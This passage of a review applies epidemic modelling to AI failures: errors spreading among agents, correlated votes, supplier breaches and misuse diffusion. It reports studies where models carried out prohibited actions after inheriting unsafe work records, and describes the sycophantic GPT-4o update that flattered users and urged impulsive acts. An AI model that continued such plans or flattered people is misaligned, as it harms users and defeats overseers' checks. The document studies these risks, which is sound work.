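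Messages to agents that have already received the claim don't cause new cases, so a more careful count includes each neighbour only once and leaves out the source. If an infectious agent is expected to send x messages to a neighbour before it is corrected, the chance that it sends any is x/(1 + x). By this count, a case with eight neighbours causes about 0.86 new cases, and one with thirty causes about 1.09. The second figure is higher because when the same number of messages is spread over more neighbours, fewer go to agents that have already received the claim.

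The simulated agents follow the same transition rules as the equations, so these runs test the mathematics and not how language models behave. The runs also leave out the voting, which Niu and colleagues calculated separately.

### Six agents with a real model

Niu and colleagues ran a test with a real model, using six instances of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI, and 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each instance had a private source that gave the correct answer. The six sources were labelled with reliabilities of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. The experimenters gave one instance, the seed, a false answer, which its neighbours received as a report with a reliability of 0.80.

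Each instance had two, four or five neighbours, depending on which of three layouts connected them. All 36 questions ran for one generation, and 12 continued until the claim stopped spreading.

| Neighbours per agent | New cases in the first generation | Adoption among exposed neighbours | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
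| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Agents with more neighbours spread the false report to more of them, while the probability of adoption stayed the same. However, this pattern follows from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the reliability labels. It adopted the false report when its own source was labelled 0.74 or 0.78, answered "unsure" at 0.80, and kept the correct answer at the three higher values. Because two of the six labels led to adoption and the experimenters rotated the labels evenly among the agents, the average number of new cases had to be one third of the number of neighbours.

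The design also explains why the fifth neighbour made no difference to how far the claim finally spread. At most two agents besides the seed had labels low enough to adopt the claim, and four neighbours per agent were enough for it to reach them. When each agent had only two neighbours, agents that kept the correct answer sometimes blocked the claim from reaching an agent that would have adopted it.

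The experiment, which Niu and colleagues call a controlled test of instruction-following, confirms that more exposure produces more cases when the adoption rate per exposure is constant. It does not estimate how often grok-4.3 would accept another agent's mistake in ordinary work, where messages rarely come with reliability scores.

### Do agents that share a model cast independent votes?

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may share errors, which would weaken their argument about voting. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much shared errors matter. They tested 13 openly available models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents that all used the same model. The tasks included mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

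The correlation between two agents' correctness averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and tasks. A correlation of 0 would mean the agents' votes were independent, and 1 would mean they were always right or wrong together.

These agents answered without seeing one another's work. Their answers were correlated because each model found some questions easy and others hard. If a model always answers the same 65% of questions correctly and gets the rest wrong, 17 copies voting together score 65%, the same as one copy. By comparison, 17 voters with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would score 90%.

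A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As the number of agents (N) grows, the equivalent number of independent agents (N_eff) approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the agents' votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that this happens because the variance of the average vote stops falling. For the 13 models, 30 agents were statistically equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. Increasing a team from 2 agents to 30 raised its voting accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the task.

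Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on how much voting can help. For questions with two possible answers, the gain over one agent is at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), however many agents vote. In the example of 32 agents, with p = 0.65 and ρ = 0.78, the maximum gain is 10 points. Accuracy could not exceed 75%, however many neighbours were added. Reaching the 90% target would require a correlation below about 0.45, which is lower than any they found among agents sharing a model.

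These figures may overstate the problem for stronger models. Most of the tested models had to answer before giving any reasons, and none had more than 20 billion parameters. The two models that reasoned first had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest, and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting in teams of 30.

Using different models helps, but only modestly. The best mixture of five models in the same tests was equivalent to about two independent agents, and it scored 83.2%, below its strongest member's 86.8%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, studied a 30-agent team drawn from three model families. The correlation was 0.879 between agents from the same family and 0.834 between agents from different families.

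Larger commercial models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time.

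Communication has benefits beyond voting. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 34.1% to 61.9% in teams of five. The gain was almost the same with one colleague (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points), so much of it probably came from a second chance to think, though the study didn't test this by having agents revise alone. After revision, teams of 30 were significantly less accurate than teams of five for six of the 13 models, and more accurate for three. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that when several agents share a wrong intermediate result, others may adopt it, which would be a form of transmission.

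This weakens the case for dense networks of similar agents, because each extra link still exposes agents to each other's errors and unsafe behaviour, while the expected gain in accuracy may be very small.

Shared errors can also make an average value of R misleading. In the example with q = 1/3 and 16 neighbours, R is 0.64. This could mean that each agent has a one-in-three chance of adopting any false claim. But if all the agents share a model, it could mean that a third of false claims convince every agent and the rest convince none. R would then be 1.92 for the convincing claims and zero for the others. A developer who averaged over many claims would conclude that the network was safely below the threshold, even though one claim in three could cause a large outbreak.

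### Errors in a fixed pipeline

Many deployments have no voting. Each tool does one job and passes its output to the next, so the main concern is whether errors cancel, add up or compound.

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026) simulates five AI tools for scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals in a primary-care practice with 1,000 synthetic patients. Its measure of amplification equals 1 when errors simply add up. Documentation and coding together scored 0.503, indicating that some of their errors cancelled out. All five tools together scored 1.009 when work flowed in one direction, and 2.245 when referrals fed back into scheduling.

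This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a wrong date returned to the first agent through a shared calendar and client summary. The study is a preprint about simulated patients, so the factor of 2.245 is not a reliable estimate for a real practice. The more useful finding is that the same five tools produced very different results depending on whether their connections formed a loop.

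### Starting an unsafe plan and adopting one

An agent can also pass on a plan for an unauthorised action, such as obtaining restricted answers instead of solving its assigned problem. Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, argue that agents may rarely start such a plan but readily continue it when another agent's work makes it look established. If so, a system could run safely for a long time and then fail in many places at once.

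Security researchers have built content that spreads between agents in simulated populations, but Wu and colleagues are mainly interested in plans that begin by accident. Let p be the chance that an agent starts an unsafe plan at one decision. Over M independent decisions, the chance of at least one seed is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each of a million decisions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a seed, the chance of at least one seed is about 63%. The expected number of seeds is one, but the actual number may be zero or several.

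Real agents' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, because many agents share a model or a prompt. Suppose the million decisions came in a thousand batches of a thousand, and every decision in a batch went the same way. The chance of at least one seed would fall to about 0.1%, but any failure would produce a thousand seeds at once. Sharing a model or prompt in this way makes failures less frequent and much larger, but the difference cannot be seen in the average number of seeds, which would still be one.

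Once a seed exists, its spread depends on other quantities. In the simplest version of the model,

R = handoffs per case × adoption probability

where handoffs, in which an affected session passes its work to another session, take the place of contacts in the earlier formula.

R does not depend on how often seeds appear. Suppose each case hands work to two other sessions, each of which adopts the unsafe plan with probability 0.4. R is then 0.8, so each seed leads to five cases on average, as in the earlier example. Training that halved the number of seeds would halve total cases, but training that halved the adoption probability would cut them by two thirds, because R would fall to 0.4 and the average outbreak to 1.67 cases. If R were above 1, reducing the number of seeds would make large outbreaks rarer, but each remaining seed would be just as likely to cause one.

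### The handoff test

Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios to test whether agents continue unsafe work. The scenarios ran in isolated simulations of workplace tasks, such as handling refunds, reviewing software and preserving legal records. In each scenario, the agent could inspect the situation, carry out a prohibited action or complete the work safely, and a protected log recorded what it did.

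Every model faced each scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, it received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, a user asked for the prohibited action. In the inherited condition, the model received a record of unfinished work that contained the same harmful request, the results of earlier inspections and a prohibited action ready to run. The only new instruction was "Continue". Harm was logged only if the model being tested carried out the action itself.

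| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Comparing the first and last columns exaggerates the effect of inheriting work, because normal tasks contained no harmful request. The direct condition is a fairer baseline. Harm was 5 to 45 points higher after inherited work than in the direct condition, so a model's refusal of a direct request did not reliably predict whether it would stop an unsafe plan already in progress.

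The evidence for this difference is stronger for some models than others. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen, two became harmful and one became safe, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues ran each scenario only once per condition, so they could not separate small effects from ordinary variation in a model's output.

They also cut the inherited record short to see how much of it was needed. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 40% of scenarios when it received the full record, but in 5%, 20% and 5% when it received roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of it. In all six harmful cases with partial records, the record ended in a complete tool call. Records that ended partway through reasoning or text led to no harm. This suggests that a fully specified action may influence the next agent more than a long unfinished argument.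 However, DeepSeek caused no harm with the same partial records, so the evidence for this pattern comes from only one model.

DeepSeek's result also shows that a run can end without harm even though the agent hasn't recovered. In the 60 runs with partial records, it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. Counting these runs as successful corrections would underestimate R, because a stalled agent might still pass on the unsafe plan.

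The test provides little evidence about how often unsafe plans begin. A model that caused no harm in 20 normal tasks could still cause harm in up to 13.9% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence bound. Researchers would need about three million independent tasks without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

The test also does not establish how readily a plan passes between agents in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues deliberately generated the records with a version of Qwen that had weakened safeguards, and presented each one to the tested model as its own history. A message from a separate agent might carry less authority or look more suspicious.

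Each test covered only one handoff. Wu and colleagues separately found communication paths between supposedly isolated agent runs, but they did not observe an unsafe plan travelling along one or measure how many handoffs an affected session makes before it recovers. With an adoption probability of 0.4, R would be above the threshold at three handoffs per case and below it at two, so the test alone is not enough to tell whether an outbreak would grow.

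## How do shared models and suppliers carry failures between organisations?

While agents pass errors to one another, organisations can fail together without exchanging anything, either because they rely on the same supplier or because models from different suppliers make the same mistakes.

### One update for every user

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. On Monday they began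 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is an almost pure case of common exposure, because the problem did not spread from user to user and OpenAI ended it for everyone centrally. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, all served by a single default personality. That figure is an upper limit on exposure and doesn't show how many people used the updated model or how many its answers harmed.

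Whether to count the supplier as a case is partly a modelling convention. If it is counted, its column in the next-generation matrix contains a very large number and every user's column contains only zeros. The spectral radius of this one-way star is zero however many users it has, so R does not measure the size of the harm. That depends on how many people rely on the supplier, how likely each is to be affected while the fault lasts, and how long it lasts.

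Suppliers usually test an update on a few customers first to try to limit how many are exposed to the same fault. OpenAI did this, and the trial users seemed to like the new model. The automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive results. A small trial limits the damage only if it measures the fault, and users' approval ratings may well rise when a model flatters them.

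The cause would also have been hard to find by checking each change separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### One supplier's keys

A supplier can also expose its customers through the access they give it. The software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent for sales. Customers use OAuth tokens to connect Drift to their other software, such as the Salesforce system where they keep sales records. These tokens are digital keys that let one program use another without a password.

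An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's security analysts, dates the thefts of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce.

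The attacker ran an automated tool against each organisation in turn, so here too the breach did not spread from one customer to another. The chat agent mattered because its supplier held keys to many companies' data. These accounts do not describe any malfunction in Drift's AI.

The number of victims depends on what counts as a case. The advisory gives no total, but CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the advisory, as saying that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News. The count of 700 may include organisations that lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any that were affected but didn't say so. A model fitted to 22 cases would give a very different estimate of the supplier's reach from one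 fitted to 700.

The breach could also have spread further, because the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, found 104 of its own API tokens (keys for its services) in the data taken from it, some of which customers could have pasted into support requests. A successful attack with those tokens would have spread the breach from Salesloft to Cloudflare and then to Cloudflare's customers. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no suspicious activity. In the first weeks, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials either, but Cloudflare expected targeted attacks later.

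So the documented damage stopped after one step, with a second step possible. But attacks through suppliers are not rare. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises the security firm Mandiant's investigations during 2025, describes attackers who break into software suppliers, steal keys and use them to enter customers' systems.

### A banking model with four layers

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models what might happen if such a chain continued. Banks buy AI services for tasks such as fraud screening and credit decisions, and the paper simulates how a compromise at one AI supplier spreads through the banking system. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells financial-crime software, a business close to the paper's subject. The data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution.

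The four layers are 60 AI suppliers, 220 banks, 1,400 financial exposures between banks, and the banks' customer accounts. Suppliers are connected to banks by 2,476 service links. The average bank uses about 11 suppliers, and the largest supplier serves 194 banks. In the main experiments, Leytes turns off an optional rule under which worried customers withdraw their deposits, so the customer accounts are used only to count how many people are affected.

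Each simulated day has four steps.

| Step | Rule | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier infection | An infected supplier can infect any other supplier that shares a bank with it. Infected suppliers recover at random and are then immune. | Infection chance α = 0.10 per day; recovery chance γ = 0.18 per day |
| Bank impairment | An infected supplier may damage each bank it serves. The chance rises with the bank's use of that supplier and its dependence on AI. | Each hit adds 0.10 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
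| Losses between banks | A badly impaired bank passes losses to banks with exposures to it. | Starts at an impairment of 0.40; loss = exposure × 0.55 × impairment |
| Default | A bank fails if the losses reaching it are too large for its capital. | Limit set at 94% of regulatory capital |

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in assets and regulatory capital of 13.5%, or $1.35 billion. It defaults if it loses more than about $1.27 billion. If one of its counterparties (the banks it deals with) has defaulted, the model sets that counterparty's impairment to 1, so an exposure of $2.3 billion is enough to make the bank default. If the counterparty is impaired at 0.40, the exposure would have to be about $5.8 billion. Defaults are therefore much rarer than impairments, and they depend heavily on which banks the compromise reaches.

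A single hit cannot raise a bank from zero to 0.40, so a bank needs at least two hits before it passes on any losses. But the count of impaired banks uses a lower cut-off of 0.30, which one hit in five would reach, so it includes some banks that cannot yet pass on losses.

Leytes ran 150 simulations that started from suppliers in three tiers of "criticality", a score for importance.

| Tier of the first supplier | Suppliers infected at peak | Banks impaired at peak | Final defaults | Loss (billion dollars) |
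|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0.0 | 0 |

A compromise at a top supplier impaired 58% of the banks on average. Top suppliers scored about 3.1 times as high as middle ones on criticality, but the losses were 8.3 times as large. Leytes attributes this to top suppliers having more very large banks as customers. When ten low-tier suppliers failed at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and the average loss was close to zero. In this model, concentration matters much more than the number of compromised suppliers.

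In another scenario, two of the five most critical suppliers were compromised together. The number of impaired banks rose from 128 to 187, and the average loss nearly doubled, to $3,021 billion. The rise in impaired banks can be explained without any special interaction between the suppliers, because if each compromise independently impaired 128 of the 220 banks, about 182 would be impaired by at least one.

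### Does a shared customer connect two suppliers?

The model's most doubtful rule is that one supplier can infect another merely because a bank buys from both. Leytes concedes that this is a simplification, since a real attacker would move between suppliers through shared code or identity systems. The simplification matters because it lets an infection keep spreading from supplier to supplier instead of stopping at the first supplier's customers.

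The reproduction number for suppliers is the daily chance of infection multiplied by the number of other suppliers within reach (k) and by the average duration of an infection, 1/γ:

R = αk/γ = 0.10 × 41 / 0.18 = 22.8

This figure, like Niu and colleagues' R, counts repeated exposures of the same neighbour. If each neighbour counts only once, R is about 15.6, still far above the threshold.

The value of k also needs checking. Leytes defines k as the average number of suppliers that share at least one bank with a given supplier, but its value matches the average number of banks per supplier, which is 41.3 (2,476 service links divided by 60 suppliers). The match may be a coincidence. Each supplier can share banks with at most 59 others, so the correct k can't raise R above 32.8, and any error would not change the conclusion that R is large.

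The result depends much more on α, for which Leytes gives no measurement. With k and γ unchanged, R reaches 1 when α is about 0.0044. The assumed value of 0.10 is about 23 times that. At α = 0.004, a chance of 1 in 250 per day, R is 0.91 and the infection eventually dies out among suppliers.

Lowering α, even to zero, does not change the exposure of the 194 banks that use the largest supplier directly. Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of a hit on every day of the compromise (an invented figure), and each day ends with an 18% chance of repair. About 38% of the banks, or 74, would then take at least one hit. A regulator can therefore accept that a dominant supplier is dangerous without accepting that a compromise spreads among suppliers like an epidemic.

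The Drift breach also suggests that a compromise doesn't spread easily from one supplier to another through a shared customer. A stolen Snowflake password exposes one customer's data, but it doesn't give the attacker control of Snowflake or access to its other customers' data. To compromise the second supplier itself, the attacker would need the shared customer to have privileged access to it, or the two suppliers to share something exploitable.

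A better model would link suppliers through the components they share. *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. A compromise in this chain can affect organisations that otherwise appear independent. For example, two fraud-screening companies with no customers in common could fail together if both run on the same model, but Leytes's rule would miss this risk. The rule would also wrongly infer a shared risk between two suppliers that have a hundred customers in common but no shared components.

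Some of the published results are also hard to reconcile with the published rules. The average bank uses about 11 suppliers, so a low-tier supplier with one typical customer can infect about ten others that share that customer. With α at 0.10, it has roughly a 91% chance of infecting at least one of them before it recovers. The infection should then usually spread to most of the 60 suppliers, much as it does from a top-tier start, but the average peak was only 6. Ten low-tier suppliers failing together should have caused a large outbreak almost every time. Adding links between banks also raised the average number of impaired banks from 128 to 141, although under the published rules only suppliers can impair a bank. The simulation code may contain rules that the paper doesn't describe, so the differences between tiers are less certain than the precise figures suggest.

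### Patch latency

Patch latency is the time between a fault's appearance at a supplier and its repair. For the GPT-4o update it was about five days, with a partial repair after three. For Drift, at least 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation of the tokens. Leytes's recovery rate implies an average of 5.6 days, but the same paper assigns average latencies of roughly 9 to 15 days to its different types of supplier.

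Customers have little control over this delay. Leytes treats it as something the supplier sets. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that the controls on an organisation's AI agents move further out of its reach as those agents interact with other organisations' agents.

If n customers rely on a faulty supplier, each has a chance h of being affected on any day, and repair takes L days, the expected number affected is

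n × [1 − (1 − h)^L]

For the same 194 banks, if h is 2%, a five-day fault affects about 19 and a ten-day fault about 35, so doubling the latency nearly doubles the number affected. If h is 30%, a five-day fault affects about 161 and a ten-day fault about 189. The increase is only 17% because most of the banks are affected within the first five days.

Leytes's results look more like the second example. Doubling patch latency raised the average number of impaired banks by 19%, from 128 to 152, and the average loss by 45%, from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion. The paper describes the effect of latency on impaired banks and extreme losses as convex, meaning that each extra day does more damage than the one before. If immediate repair keeps damage close to zero, convex damage would at least double when latency doubles. The simulated increases are much smaller, probably in part because the number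 of banks is limited.

Faster repair helps even when nearly everyone has already been exposed, because it shortens the time each person spends with the fault. OpenAI's update reached its users within two days, so rolling it back on the third day instead of the fifth might have barely changed the number of people exposed, but it would have spared them two days of bad advice. A model that records each user only as affected or unaffected would leave out most of that benefit.

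Customers may also still have damage to deal with after the supplier has made its repair. Salesloft cut off Drift's connections for all its customers before telling them, The Record reported, but it couldn't recover the data. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat their data as compromised, search it for passwords and keys, and replace any they found. For these customers, the relevant delay lasted until they had finished that work. Leytes's published rules cannot represent this further delay because they give banks no way to recover from impairment. A more realistic model would give each customer its own repair time, starting when it learns of the fault.

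### Failing together without a common supplier

Two banks that use different models from different companies may still reject the same honest customer. Their models may have been trained on similar data, or the customer's circumstances may be difficult for any current model to assess. Both banks can then make the same error without a failure spreading from one to the other or a single faulty update affecting both.

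A firm's average error rate doesn't show whether other firms fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three firms that each wrongly reject two out of ten good job candidates. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers. If the firms reject three separate pairs, every candidate gets at least two offers. Each firm's error rate is 20% in both cases.

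To see how often real systems fail together, the researchers used records of commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, collected between 2020 and 2022. They compared three services on each of eleven test sets. Multiplying the three error rates gives the share of items that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent. The results below are for one test set from each type of task.

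| Task (test set) | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all eleven test sets, the services failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improving one service did little to reduce these joint failures. On average, items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon's sentiment service improved on the WAIMAI test set between 2020 and 2021, none of its 303 corrections were on items that the other two services had also got wrong.

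These services predate today's large language models, but the 2026 studies described earlier also found correlated errors. Kohli's 2.2 effective votes from nine models imply an average correlation of about 0.39, and Fortuna and Bertalanič's figure for agents from different model families was 0.83. Both studies used test questions, so neither measured how often two organisations' deployed systems fail on the same real case. Differences in the instructions and documents that organisations give their systems could lower the correlation in practice.

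A calculation for two organisations shows what such correlations would mean. If each fails on a share p of cases and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail on the same case is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p fixed at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation, ρ | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
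| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 10% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 45% |
| 0.83 | 8.5% | 3.1% | 85% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 100% |

In every row, the average error is the same, and a thousand cases produce 200 failures across the two organisations. Correlation changes how those failures are distributed. When it is higher, fewer people experience any failure, but more are failed by both organisations and left without an alternative. That number rises from ten people in a thousand at zero correlation to 45 at a correlation of 0.39.

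The effect is proportionally greater for rare failures. If each organisation fails once in a thousand cases, a correlation of 0.39 makes joint failure about 390 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

Two models' failures can be correlated even if the models fail independently on any given case, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and each model fails on 45% of those and 1.25% of the rest. Each model's average error is 10%, but both fail on 4.1% of all cases, four times the figure for independence. With ten organisations, each using such a model, the chance that all of them fail on the same case is about 1 in 15,000. A simulation that gave each organisation an independent 10% chance of failure would put it at 1 in 10 billion. A modeller can avoid this error by first drawing how hard the case is and then drawing each organisation's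 result given that difficulty, without adding any links between the organisations.

The distinction also affects the value of a backup supplier. If the main supplier goes offline, a second supplier with separate infrastructure will probably still be working. But in the example above, with a correlation of 0.39, the second supplier's model is also wrong in 45% of the cases that the main supplier's model gets wrong. An organisation can estimate its own figure by running both models on the same past cases and counting how often the second is wrong when the first is.

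## How does misuse spread among the people who use a system?

People choose whether to copy a misuse, and they can change their minds. A person may see a harmful use of an AI tool, know how to copy it and decline, then join in a week later because everyone else seems to be doing it. Research on how people take up new products and join social movements is therefore useful here alongside epidemiology.

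### The feature, the platform and the accounts

A model of misuse needs at least three layers: the AI feature that makes the act possible, the platform where the results circulate, and the accounts that see them and may imitate them. Seeing a result is the contact, and the adoption probability splits into willingness to copy and access to the feature:

R = people who see a case's results × share who would copy them × share who can use the feature.

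If 200 people see the results, all of them can use the feature, and one in 100 would copy the misuse, R is 2. If the provider limits the feature to a quarter of those people, R falls to 0.5, even though the same number see the results.

Different companies often control the feature and the platform. The voice-cloning company in the earlier example can change its tool but has to rely on the forum to delete a post.

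### Independent adoption and imitation

Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) modelled first purchases of household goods on the assumption that their timing depends on how many people have already bought. In the notation of Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, the equation is

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

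where F is the share of potential users who have adopted so far. The rate p covers people who adopt without copying earlier adopters, including those who respond to news or advertising. The rate q measures imitation, and is unrelated to the q in the agent model of Niu and colleagues.

Suppose a million people could misuse a feature, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.4 a day. These are invented values.

| Day | People who have adopted | New adopters a day |
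|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 119,000 | 42,800 |
| 15 | 505,000 | 100,500 |
| 20 | 883,000 | 41,300 |

New adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 14.9 days, at (p + q)²/(4q) of the population per day, or about 100,500 people. About 15,000 of the million people adopt independently, and the other 985,000 imitate.

Halving p, the rate at which people try the misuse unprompted, delays the peak by less than two days and hardly changes its height. Halving q, the rate at which people copy others, moves the peak to day 26 and halves its height. In this example, making the results of misuse less visible would help far more than discouraging the few who try it unprompted.

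The equation treats everyone as equally exposed to everyone else. *The Bass diffusion model on networks with correlations and inhomogeneous advertising* (2016) models the same process on a network where people have very different numbers of contacts. In one example, adoption peaked at about 4.1 time units instead of 6.1.

Bass's equation also has no threshold, because adopters never stop influencing others and the whole population eventually adopts. This fits refrigerator sales better than misuse. If an adopter's results stay visible for only a limited time, each early adopter brings in about 0.4 others a day during that time. R is 2 if the results stay visible for five days and 0.8 if for two.

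### Disabling the feature or removing accounts

If the provider disables the feature on day 10, when 119,000 people have adopted, p and q both fall to zero and the remaining 881,000 people cannot adopt.

If it instead removes half of the adopters' accounts, nearly 60,000, along with everything they posted, new adoptions drop from about 43,000 a day to 22,000. But the feature still works and the remaining adopters still attract imitators, so new adoptions rise again. They peak on day 17 instead of day 15, at about 89,000 a day instead of 100,500.

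Continuous removal works better. If moderators take down each adopter's account and results after an average of 1.25 days, R is 0.5. New adopters then total about 2,000 a day, including the thousand who adopt independently. Moderators have to keep up that pace for as long as the feature is available, and the calculation assumes that nobody they remove opens a new account.

Disabling a feature also stops its legitimate uses, and some people will look for another tool. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied the "Adult Requests" section of 4chan, an anonymous forum, around the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images. There were more posts than the number statistically estimated for the same period without the law, and 86.1% of the posts sampled were requests for sexual deepfakes. MrDeepFakes, a large deepfake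 pornography site, closed at about the same time, on 4 May 2025, so some of the increase may have come from its former users. Either way, a fall in misuse on one service can overstate the fall in misuse overall.

### When one example is not enough

In Bass's equation, a single adopter can persuade someone. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that costly, risky or controversial behaviour often needs reinforcement from several people, which they call a complex contagion. The number of sources matters, not the number of exposures, so seeing one friend do something five times still counts as one source.

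They suggest four reasons why people might wait for others to act first. An act may become more worthwhile as others join, more believable when several people vouch for it, more acceptable when several people do it, or more exciting in a crowd. Acceptability seems especially relevant to misuse, since someone who sees many others break a rule may conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

When people need several sources before they adopt a behaviour (a complex contagion), different connections help it spread. Centola and Macy place people on a ring, each tied to the two nearest neighbours on either side. A single tie across the ring creates a shortcut if one source is enough, but if people need two, a shortcut takes three ties between the same two neighbourhoods. Replacing local ties with random ones can also break the chain along which the behaviour was spreading. In their simulations, too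 many random ties stopped complex contagions altogether.

That result depends on a strict rule that nobody adopts a behaviour after seeing only one example. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) show that even a small chance of adopting after one example can make long ties speed up the spread again, provided that adopters rarely give up the behaviour. For a threshold of two among a million people, that chance has to be well above about one in a thousand per round. They cite studies of real behaviour in which a substantial share of people adopted after seeing one adopter, and seeing a second raised the adoption rate less than fivefold. A strict threshold is therefore hard to defend for misuse, because some people will copy the first example they see.

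A softer threshold could still affect timing. Suppose each person sees posts from 50 randomly chosen accounts. When 0.1% of accounts have adopted, 4.9% of people see at least one adopter and 0.12% see two or more. When 1% have adopted, 40% see at least one and 8.9% see two or more. A tenfold increase in adopters therefore increases the number of people who see two or more by a factor of about 75.

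As with the overloaded search tool, R is zero under a strict threshold of two, but a large enough group of cases can start an outbreak. A celebrity's post or a news story could create that group by prompting many people to act at once. A public feed also shows people posts from strangers, so they can see several adopters without belonging to a close circle of friends.

### What share of acts did earlier acts trigger?

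Self-exciting models, also known as Hawkes processes, work from the times of events. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) describes them as processes in which each event raises the probability of further events. The rate of new acts at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate from outside causes, and φ is the extra rate that an act at the earlier time tᵢ contributes. The extra rate usually fades with time. Researchers choose the μ and φ that best fit the recorded times.

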